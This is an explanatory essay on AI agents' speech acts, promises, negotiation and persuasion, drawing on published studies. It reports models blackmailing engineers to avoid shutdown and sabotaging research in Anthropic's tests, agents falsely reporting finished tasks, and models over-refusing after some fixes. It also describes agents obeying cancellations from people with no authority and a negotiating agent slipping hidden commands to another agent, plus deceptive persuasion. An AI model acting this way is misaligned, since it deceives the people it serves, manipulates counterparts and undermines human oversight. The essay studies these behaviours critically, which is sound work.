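Researchers can sort a model's sentences into Searle's five classes without settling who is speaking. Milkowski and Weninger did this in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and a few are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whether to eject a player. Copies of one language model, Llama 3.2, played every role in 1,100 games of four to eight players. Another model, Google's Gemini, assigned 34,882 utterances from the meetings to these classes.

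| Class | Crewmates | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Directives | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Assertives | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Commissives and expressives together | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| Declarations | None | None |

Impostors made statements of fact, such as denials and explanations, about three times as often as crewmates did, but the difference was only about one utterance in eighty.

Even that small difference is hard to trust. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances agreed on only 72% of them, and Gemini agreed with people equally often. When Milkowski and Weninger ran Gemini three times on the full set, all three labels matched for only 40.9% of utterances. If each run had labelled 98% of the utterances as directives, at least 94% would have received that label every time, so at least one run must have labelled far fewer as directives.

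Better labels would still not reveal what the agents intended. "Let's all check Electrical next" is a directive because of how other players would take it, even if nothing in the model resembled a wish that they go there. Labels for deception have the same limit. Milkowski and Weninger found that 91.2% of the deceptive utterances were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, which they define as statements the speaker knows to be false. But a game log that shows an agent was not where it said it was can't establish that the agent knew this or wanted to mislead anyone.

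Milkowski and Weninger accept this, and suggest that the vagueness may come from training that rewards plausible, inoffensive answers. Each agent also wrote out its "thinking process", but that text came from the same model, so it can't settle the matter by itself. The researchers could measure outcomes more directly, and found that no kind of deception predicted which side won.

### What depends on the answer

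Sincerity and blame depend on who, if anyone, is speaking. If the assistant has no beliefs, it can't have lied when it posted that a rival's machine had failed an inspection, though the post may still be false. If the assistant was only a proxy, an apology should come from the firm. If Löhr is right, some complaints should be addressed to the assistant itself, though it is hard to see what anyone would gain from that.

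A message's effects on its recipient don't depend on whether it counts as a speech act or whose act it is. A supplier who turns away another buyer because of an acceptance loses that sale whether the acceptance came from the assistant, the firm or nobody. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) similarly separate acts from effects when they study text that demeans or stereotypes people. They classify what a system does as illocutionary acts and the harm as a perlocutionary effect, a result of those acts in the world.

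We can also criticise a statement without deciding whether the model believes it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) describes a chatbot that tells a customer to expect a package in three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records. DeVilling judges the statement by the evidence available to the system. The owner of the rental firm could judge a delivery notice the same way, by checking whether the assistant had looked at the calendar before it wrote "Friday".

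The supplier's reliance matters as well as its loss. It was reasonable for the supplier to act on the email, because it came from the firm's address, answered the supplier's own quote and used the words buyers normally use. The firm chose to let the assistant send such emails, and could have prevented the mistake more easily than the supplier could have detected it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) makes the related point that a company shouldn't be able to honour its chatbot's statements when it likes and disavow them when it doesn't. Courts have their own rules, and a German court has rejected the defence that a clinic's chatbot was a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026).

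Not all reliance is reasonable. The customer who told a car dealer's assistant to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1 had no good reason to expect the car. Similarly, if the rental firm stated in every email that orders need the owner's confirmation, a supplier who shipped without it would be taking a risk.

The owner can therefore decide whether (d) needs approval without first deciding whether a language model has intentions. The owner only needs to ask what the supplier will probably do after reading the email, whether that response would be reasonable, and how much harm it would do if the email was a mistake. The same questions apply to the delivery notice.

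## What happens when an agent promises or bargains?

How far a customer can rely on a delivery notice depends on what the notice commits the firm to. Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) gave software designers a way to specify such commitments. Each commitment has a *debtor*, who owes it to a *creditor* to bring about some result, and a *context*, the group whose rules apply and which settles disputes. In an example from Singh's later essay *Commitments in multiagent systems*, eBay is the context and can penalise a seller who doesn't ship the goods.

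The later essay also stresses that most commitments are conditional, so the debtor owes nothing until something else happens. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a deadline. Suppose the owner of the rental firm asks for a reminder to pay a bill, and the assistant replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow." The table compares this promise with the email that accepts the supplier's price.

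| | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | "We accept your price of $4,800" |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | The assistant, if it can owe anything | The rental firm |
| Creditor | The owner | The supplier |
| What the debtor owes | A reminder | $4,800 |
| Condition | Tomorrow comes | The supplier delivers the goods |
| Deadline | The end of tomorrow | The date on the invoice |
| Who can release the debtor | The owner | The supplier |

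What the debtor believes or intends doesn't appear in any row. Singh imagines that Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera, perhaps only to stop her from taking another offer. Bianca is committed even if she doesn't mean the offer and Alessia suspects this, and Alessia can complain if no camera arrives. Similarly, an airline that sells 120 tickets for 100 seats is committed to every passenger, though it can't be planning to seat them all.

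Singh points out that people can create, cancel or release a commitment just by saying the right thing, but can't always fulfil one that way. The assistant makes its promise by writing four words, but some piece of software has to run tomorrow for the promise to be kept.

### Promises that nothing can keep

A chatbot normally runs only when somebody writes to it. If it has no scheduler and promises to send a reminder tomorrow morning, it is making a promise it already can't keep. Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*. Unlike an ordinary broken promise, which shows up only later, an empty commitment can be detected immediately by comparing the reply with the agent's tools.

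They distinguish three ways a promise can be impossible. The agent may lack the means, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool. It may not be running at the right time, as with the reminder. Or the promise may depend on somebody else, as when an agent says "A colleague will call you back" but has no way to contact one.

An agent that does have a reminder tool can fail differently, by promising a reminder and never calling the tool. Agents also sometimes write "Done! Reminder set" when they have set no reminder, which is a false report rather than a promise. In all these cases the user leaves expecting a reminder that won't come.

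Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," and sent them to models in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basics such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one thing to the basics: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass work to human staff. In half the runs, the instructions also stated what the agent could do after the conversation ended.

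With no tools and nothing stated, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses. Most failures were empty promises, and the rest were false reports of finished work. Failure rates ranged from about 35% for Qwen3.5 9B to about 60% for Ministral 3 14B. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, mostly because it told users it couldn't do what they asked.

The 45.9% figure probably overstates how often users would meet these failures. About half of the requests came from templates the researchers wrote, which produced far more failures than requests taken from voice assistants or customer support. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human reviewers thought were fine. Correcting for this alone lowers the figure to at least 31.5%, which is still high. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own, so its low failure rate should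 be treated with some caution.

Giving the models a scheduler cut the open models' failures to 14.8%, but the models could then make a promise without calling the tool. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed a call, excluding replies that were really asking for a detail, such as the time of the reminder. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%. That model often asked a question before scheduling anything, which is slower but doesn't give the user a false impression.

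The researchers tried three fixes on the open models. In the first, they told the model the facts about when it runs. In the second, they instructed it to call the right tool or admit that it couldn't help. In the third, they ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. A model can avoid every empty promise by refusing everything, so they also counted needless refusals, where the model turned down something it could have done.

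| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Extra needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | |
| State the facts | 25% | 15% | 1.9 points |
| Instruct the model to call the tool or decline | 5% | 10% | 8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 0.8 points |

Stating the facts has almost no downside and helps a model that has no tools, but it doesn't get a model to use a scheduler. The stricter instructions made models refuse to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting did best on these figures, though it increased needless refusals by 5 points in the setup with a memory. The same checker picked out the bad replies and scored the new ones, so any failure it missed was neither corrected nor counted.

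Rewriting the message also leaves the tool calls unchanged. An owner who asked for a reminder now learns that there isn't one, which is better than a false promise, but still has to remember the bill.

Action controls on tools don't address this problem. A permission rule can only check calls the agent makes, and here the agent has failed to make one it should have made.

### Who can call off a promise?

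An agent that can keep its promises also has to know when it no longer owes them. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from October 2026 by many of the same researchers, studies this by putting an agent in a team's company chat channel. Alice asks the agent to book a room called Maple. It promises to do so once the meeting's agenda is final, but later somebody tells it not to bother.

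Obeying whoever ranks highest, the usual way to handle conflicting instructions, works badly for promises. When Bob tells the agent not to book the room it promised Alice, he is trying to waive something it owes her. Alice can release the agent from its promise, and so can a junior colleague whom she has asked to decide for her, but her manager can't do so merely by outranking her. Wei and colleagues call this power *standing*, and a person can have it over one promise but not another.

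A manager's rank gives them the power to cancel a commitment only if the company has adopted a rule that says so. In Singh's scheme, either the creditor or the context can release a commitment. Wei and colleagues accept that without a stated rule there is no single right answer about whether a manager's direct cancellation is valid, and they leave those cases out of most of their scores.

Suppose the rental firm has promised a customer a digger, and on Thursday the owner tells the assistant not to send it. The assistant should presumably obey, but the owner can't release the firm from its promise, and somebody still has to tell the customer before the crew turns up. In Singh's terms, the owner has *cancelled* the commitment, which a debtor (here, the firm) can do at the risk of a penalty. Only the customer or the context can *release* the firm from it.

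The researchers built 1,440 chat episodes, used 360 to tune the test and report results for the other 1,080. They varied who called off the promise (Alice, her chosen delegate, a colleague, her manager or a bot) and whether they did so directly, by hinting or by passing on what Alice had supposedly said. In half of the episodes, the agent's instructions included a policy that only the requester, or someone they name, may cancel a request, and that the agent must check any other cancellation with the requester.

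The agent could err by carrying out a promise that Alice or her delegate had cancelled, or by dropping one without asking Alice, on the word of someone who had no authority to cancel it.

| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise: no policy | With policy | Wrongly dropped a promise: no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 62% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 43% | 19% | 5% |
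| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 25% | 61% | 56% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 49% | 58% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 8% | 64% | 21% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 28% | 1% |

Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma mostly lost track of the cancellation. In one transcript, the agent replies, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then books Maple a few messages later, when it learns the agenda is final. A policy about who may cancel doesn't help much with this, because the agent had already accepted the cancellation.

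Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of the promise but dropped it too readily. Without the policy, they dropped it in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when a colleague with no standing directly told them to. The averages in the table are lower because they include hints and messages from bots, which the models obeyed less often. Rank affected GPT-6.1 Sol most when the message was unclear. It dropped the promise in 86% of runs after a manager's hint, compared with 22% after a colleague's hint.

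The agents forgot some of the promises they wrongly dropped. Llama dropped 64% of promises that nobody had tried to cancel, so its 61% in the table is not evidence of obedience. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped 17% of such promises, partly because one task asked the agent to post an announcement without supplying the text.

Without the policy, five of the six models also obeyed a colleague who told them to go ahead after Alice had cancelled, each in at least 67% of runs. This seems more worrying than a dropped promise, because the agent takes an action after the only person entitled to it has called it off.

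Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a written ledger of each promise, who it was owed to and whether it was still open. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had never carried out a cancelled promise. The ledger cut the rate of that error from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 4% for Gemma, though Llama largely failed to act on its own entries. But without the policy, the agents also recorded cancellations from people who had no standing to cancel, in 42% to 85% of runs depending on the model, and then acted on those records.

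Adding the ledger to the policy raised the share of episodes GPT-6 Luna handled correctly from 49% to 83%. The other four models improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. The design of the record also matters. When the researchers supplied a list that named the creditor but never noted cancellations, Gemma carried out 74% of cancelled promises instead of 53%, presumably because the list still showed them as open.

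The episodes are scripted and cover simple office jobs, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real team. Still, a firm that lets several people instruct one assistant would do well to tell it who may cancel what and have it record cancellations.

### Discounts for the asking

A bargain consists of commitments too. Singh treats a merchant's offer as a commitment to supply the goods if the buyer accepts the terms, so an agent that haggles can create a new commitment with each offer it sends. Whether a quoted price counts as an offer depends on custom. A stockbroker quoting a price is only reporting the last trade, while a shop is usually offering to sell. Offers also stay open for different lengths of time. A quote for business supplies might last 30 days, and an airline's fare a minute.

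Anthropic tested a Claude agent, nicknamed Claudius, as a shopkeeper in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. In the first phase, Anthropic found that customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and reducing prices it had already quoted. It gave some things away, including a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

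Claudius also missed a chance to profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. Anthropic suspects that the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. Making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price helped more.

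An AI manager is therefore a weak check on an AI salesperson if both give in to the same requests. Many of the employees were trying to trick the shop's AI for fun, so ordinary customers might have done less damage. But suppliers and customers who bargain for a living have better reasons to keep trying.

Agents can also persuade each other to make concessions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job in about 120,000 negotiations (MIT Sloan later reported more than 180,000). Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the instructions.

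Agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often but got less out of each deal. Agents with forceful instructions got more. The agent that won the most for itself slipped commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, a trick that wouldn't work on a person. It then answered worse offers with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question from a popular book on negotiation. Its opponents gave the experience some of the lowest ratings in the competition.

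Before bargaining, the overall winner worked out its goals, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and it kept this analysis from the other agent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and did well on both its own gains and its opponents' ratings. Good instructions can therefore make up for some of a model's weakness, although GPT-4o-mini is now old and newer models may need less help.

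### Who loses when agents trade

When two agents bargain, the person with the weaker agent may get a worse deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent for each employee traded in a Slack channel with a $100 budget. The agents made deals without prior approval. In the run whose deals were carried out, they agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them.

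Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

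People didn't seem to notice. They rated both models' deals almost equally fair, and of the 28 people represented once by each model, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. They may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. But someone who can't tell that an agent is getting bad prices has no reason to replace it or start checking its deals.

Instructions mattered less here than in the negotiation competition. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard didn't get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The two results don't really conflict, because the contestants had several rounds to test and improve their instructions, while the employees had a short interview.

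Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes other research that found a smaller gap. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more. New goods have a list price, which perhaps leaves a clever seller less room to bargain than a second-hand bike does.

Overspending can be a larger problem. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs about $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount but agreed to pay $900, committing the buyer to $400 more than the budget.

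*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) uses a test that can expose this mistake. Nine models trade 50 products with each other, and the buyer's budget ranges from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, no price suits both sides, so a sensible agent should walk away, which an agent that treats every agreement as a success will be bad at doing.

An agent can also buy badly while staying within its budget. For *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and businesses that answered first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first acceptable offer does no harm if later ones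 are no better, but the agents often didn't wait to compare them.

Stronger models resisted manipulation better. Businesses in the simulation tried fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and text disguised as instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used disguised instructions. However, Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models that took the first proposal every time in some conditions, so an agent that resists manipulation apparently doesn't always choose carefully.

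Newer work suggests that models now reach agreement reliably but slowly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares how models and a mathematically rational negotiator bargain over supply contracts. When the seller made the first offer, the models agreed 99.4% of the time and secured 96.1% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, while the rational negotiator took one and a half. Once the study counted the cost of delay, the models kept only 65.8% of the gains, while the rational negotiator kept 92.9%.

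In another recent comparison, *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), calculating agents of this kind gained the most by making aggressive proposals, which others frequently rejected. A firm that judged its agent by how often it closed a deal would have missed both differences.

### An obligation without a tool call

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic didn't give Claudius a way to pay for things, so that it would check with a person before each purchase, but it could still make agreements. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, another agent, was enthusiastic and wrote out terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

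When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius asked that person to act as its security officer and began negotiating a wage of $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum. It had no authority to hire anyone. In both cases, a colleague stopped the deal, and the limit on payments played no part.

The rental firm could have the same problem with a plain reply. Suppose it puts the assistant on its website, and a customer asks what a digger costs for a week. The assistant answers, "We can do the week for $900." As with the car dealer's $1 offer, no tool runs. But if the customer says yes, the firm has promised a digger at that price, whether or not a court would enforce it. The assistant may call a booking tool afterwards, but by then a check on the tool can only affect whether the firm keeps its promise.

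Singh argues that an offer to sell a camera commits the sender in plain English, whatever the software designer calls it. Singh therefore finds it hard to take seriously designers' occasional worry that describing a message as a commitment will create new legal liabilities. Leaving promises out of the firm's records would only make it harder to find out what the assistant has promised.

A market can be designed so that ordinary talk doesn't close a deal. In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, agents could chat freely, but a seller had to make an offer as a structured proposal that listed the items and prices. A buyer accepted it by sending a payment that named the proposal, and software could check the amount at that point. The agents in Project Deal had no such format and made their agreements in ordinary sentences.

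The rental firm can't impose such a format on everyone who writes to it, so a customer who has been told "$900 for the week" will expect to pay $900.

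## If the listener decides what to do, is persuasion still an action?

Suppose the rental firm's assistant persuades a customer to hire a larger digger than the job needs. Like the $900 quote, this takes only words. But persuading is one of Austin's perlocutionary acts, so it succeeds only if the customer is convinced. The customer could have said no, which seems a good reason to worry less about persuasion than about a deleted file or an unauthorised payment.

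### The case for leniency

John Stuart Mill gave a famous version of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society could restrict conduct that harms other people, but he wanted to protect a good deal of speech even when it does harm. In his example, a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers, who traded in grain, starve the poor, but someone who shouts the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that newspaper readers have time to hear the other side before anyone gets hurt, while the mob may act before hearing it.

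In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon made a related argument from the listener's autonomy. Adults are entitled to make up their own minds, so they can't accept a state that decides which arguments they may hear. On this kind of view, a government may not suppress speech just because it might persuade people to do something harmful. If someone reads a pamphlet claiming that private property is robbery and then burgles a house, the burglar is mainly to blame because they weighed the argument and chose to act on it.

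The same reasoning seems to apply to an agent. If the assistant deletes a customer's booking, the customer loses it whatever they think, but if it recommends a larger digger, they can ask a friend, compare prices or ignore the email.

But Mill and Scanlon were writing about what a state may forbid. The owner who wants to approve the assistant's sales emails isn't censoring anyone, because a firm may decide what it says in its own name. Mill and Scanlon's argument applies more strongly to a company whose model talks to hundreds of millions of people, since its rules affect which arguments much of the public will hear. Their point about responsibility still applies to the rental firm, which has probably done nothing wrong if the customer had good information and chose freely.

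### Where the argument runs out

A listener's choice excuses the speaker only if the listener had what they needed to make it. Almost everyone accepts that the law may restrict some speech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples such as threats, bribery, defamation and labelling a drug as safe when it can kill. People who take the drug choose to do so, but they lack the information they need because the label is false.

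Scanlon came to think that his theory needed more detail, partly for this reason. Listeners have an interest in accurate information, so a rule against fraud can respect their autonomy. They also have interests besides hearing arguments. Another critic of the theory pointed out that an autonomous person would not want to be murdered by people a speaker has incited.

The most important exceptions are deception, threats, listeners who can't weigh what they're told, and situations with no time to reflect. Agents probably don't often make threats in ordinary business, but they do often make false statements, because a model can confidently state a delivery date it hasn't checked. An agent that writes to thousands of people will also reach some who are confused, very young or in a panic. A shop assistant might notice this, but an agent may have only a name and an email address.

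Agents can produce claims faster than anybody can check them, even if they don't usually create emergencies like the one outside the corn dealer's house. They also tend to work in private, which further weakens Mill's argument. Mill expected open debate to do the most good for the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", who hears both sides. A rival firm can at least answer a public post about its failed inspection, but a private chat with an agent has no bystander and nobody to argue the other side.

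### How well do models persuade?

Researchers can measure how far people resist a persuasive model. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a fixed position, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

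A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, while a version from August 2024 moved them by 8.6. The researchers believe the two were about the same size, so the difference probably came from later training. Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% in one comparison and 52% in another. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

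Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. Opinions moved by 10.6 points with that instruction, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. So far, this fits Scanlon's picture fairly well, because people changed their minds when given reasons.

But many of the reasons the models gave were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used another model, which they tested against professional fact-checkers, to rate about 467,000 claims. It rated 81% as accurate, but most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its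 claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce as many facts as possible runs out of true ones. If so, a rule against deliberate lying wouldn't prevent most of the false claims, because they are a by-product of making so many claims.

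In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant so that it could tailor its arguments added only 0.4 points on average. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found signs that tailoring matters more. People in their study debated a person or GPT-4 live over several rounds. Without personal information, GPT-4's lead over human debaters was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. But GPT-4 is now old and the later experiments were far larger, so tailoring probably matters less on average than many people feared.

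Being more persuasive than another stranger isn't a very high bar. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people who had much more practice. The models and humans all tried to change opinions on the same ten UK policy questions, in text chats that usually lasted about 15 minutes. The human persuaders, except for the ordinary online workers, competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

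| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | None required | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points |
| Selected online workers | Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major competitions, with about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
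| The same debaters after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 points |

The debaters even chose the issues. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

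The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. They limited both at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more, but the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

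Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. This is a serious problem for the argument from free choice, because listeners were free to reject the false claims but apparently couldn't tell which claims were false.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable. The researchers had wondered whether long, fast messages leave people too little opportunity to think of objections. If that were the explanation, one would expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the human effect, but it didn't.

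### From opinions to actions

A temporary change of opinion does little harm unless someone acts on it, but people often act the same day. A customer who has hired the larger digger still has to pay for it after changing their mind.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which they asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. The eight petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation of about seven minutes with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

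The comparison between AI and professional canvassers also measured real donations. After the conversation, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The petition experiments also suggest that getting people to act is different from changing their minds. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the worst of eight methods for getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Asking people to plan how they would act added 21.2 points, and building up from smaller commitments added 20.6. A mixture of all the methods added 23.7.

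This makes it harder to say that the listener weighs reasons and then acts on the conclusion. But the effect on signing was mostly among people who already supported the cause, so the AI may mostly have got them to do something they already believed in. It would be odd to call that manipulation if the conversation was honest. The experiments also paid people to keep chatting, and signing a petition takes little effort. Outside a study, many people would close the window, though a customer who has written to the rental firm is already waiting for an answer.

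Even so, each person's freedom to refuse is a weaker excuse when an agent talks to many people. Someone who urges one friend to sign a petition can't be sure what the friend will do. A campaign that has the same conversation with 10,000 people, and gets results like those in the second experiment, can expect nearly 2,000 extra signatures. Each of those people will have chosen to sign, and the campaign can't predict who they will be, but it can predict the total well enough to be responsible for it, much as an advertiser is.

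### An experiment without consent

Unlike the participants in these experiments, users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview had not agreed to take part in an experiment that came to light there in April 2025. People use the forum to post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, describes how a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand comments. The accounts used false identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

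The researchers defended themselves in a note to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was important and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They had also checked every comment by hand to make sure it wasn't harmful. A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025) that the wider project was about whether AI could reduce political polarisation.

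They could have added that the users had come to the forum to have their minds changed. Someone who posts an opinion and asks strangers to argue against it is surely as willing a listener as anyone.

But these users had agreed to argue with other people who meant what they said. A comment from a survivor of sexual assault carries weight because the writer seems to know something the reader doesn't. The reader can judge the comment's reasoning but can't discover that the experience behind it never happened. So the case falls under deception, even if every argument in the comments was sound.

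Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had told them that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) adds that the researchers didn't follow it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it had called the risks minimal in its reply to the moderators and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

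The risk from any one comment may fairly be called "minimal", though the information scientist Casey Fiesler argued that manipulating people without their consent can't be low-risk. A research director at Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, where people may stop debating if they can't trust that they are talking to other people. The moderators didn't object to persuasion research in itself. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, which didn't involve experimenting on people without their knowledge.

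### When the message narrows the choice

A threat can succeed without the hearer believing anything false. "Pay me or I'll publish the photographs" works better the more carefully the victim thinks about it. The victim still has a choice, but the blackmailer has removed the option the victim would have taken, which was to keep both the money and the secret. So the victim's decision to pay doesn't excuse the blackmailer.

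Not all pressure is like this. The rental firm's assistant might remind a customer that returning the digger late will incur a fee, but the customer agreed to that fee in the contract. It would be different if the assistant offered to keep quiet about the customer's unpaid debts if the customer deleted a bad review.

In 2025, Anthropic published a study that placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in training. Almost all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. When a model was acting as an agent in a dramatic situation, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

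Anthropic first trained a model on thousands of examples of it behaving well in similar dilemmas. The average rate of misconduct over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

The most efficient training material was a set of chats in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The chats contained no agents, yet they worked as well as the best of the other methods with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Teaching a model in chat why some actions are wrong apparently can affect what it does with tools, even though the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira showed that training it to refuse in chat may not make its tool calls safe.

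The blackmail rate was near zero by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the original result mostly describes earlier Claude models. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the test, and in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. A low score on a test that resembles a model's training is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

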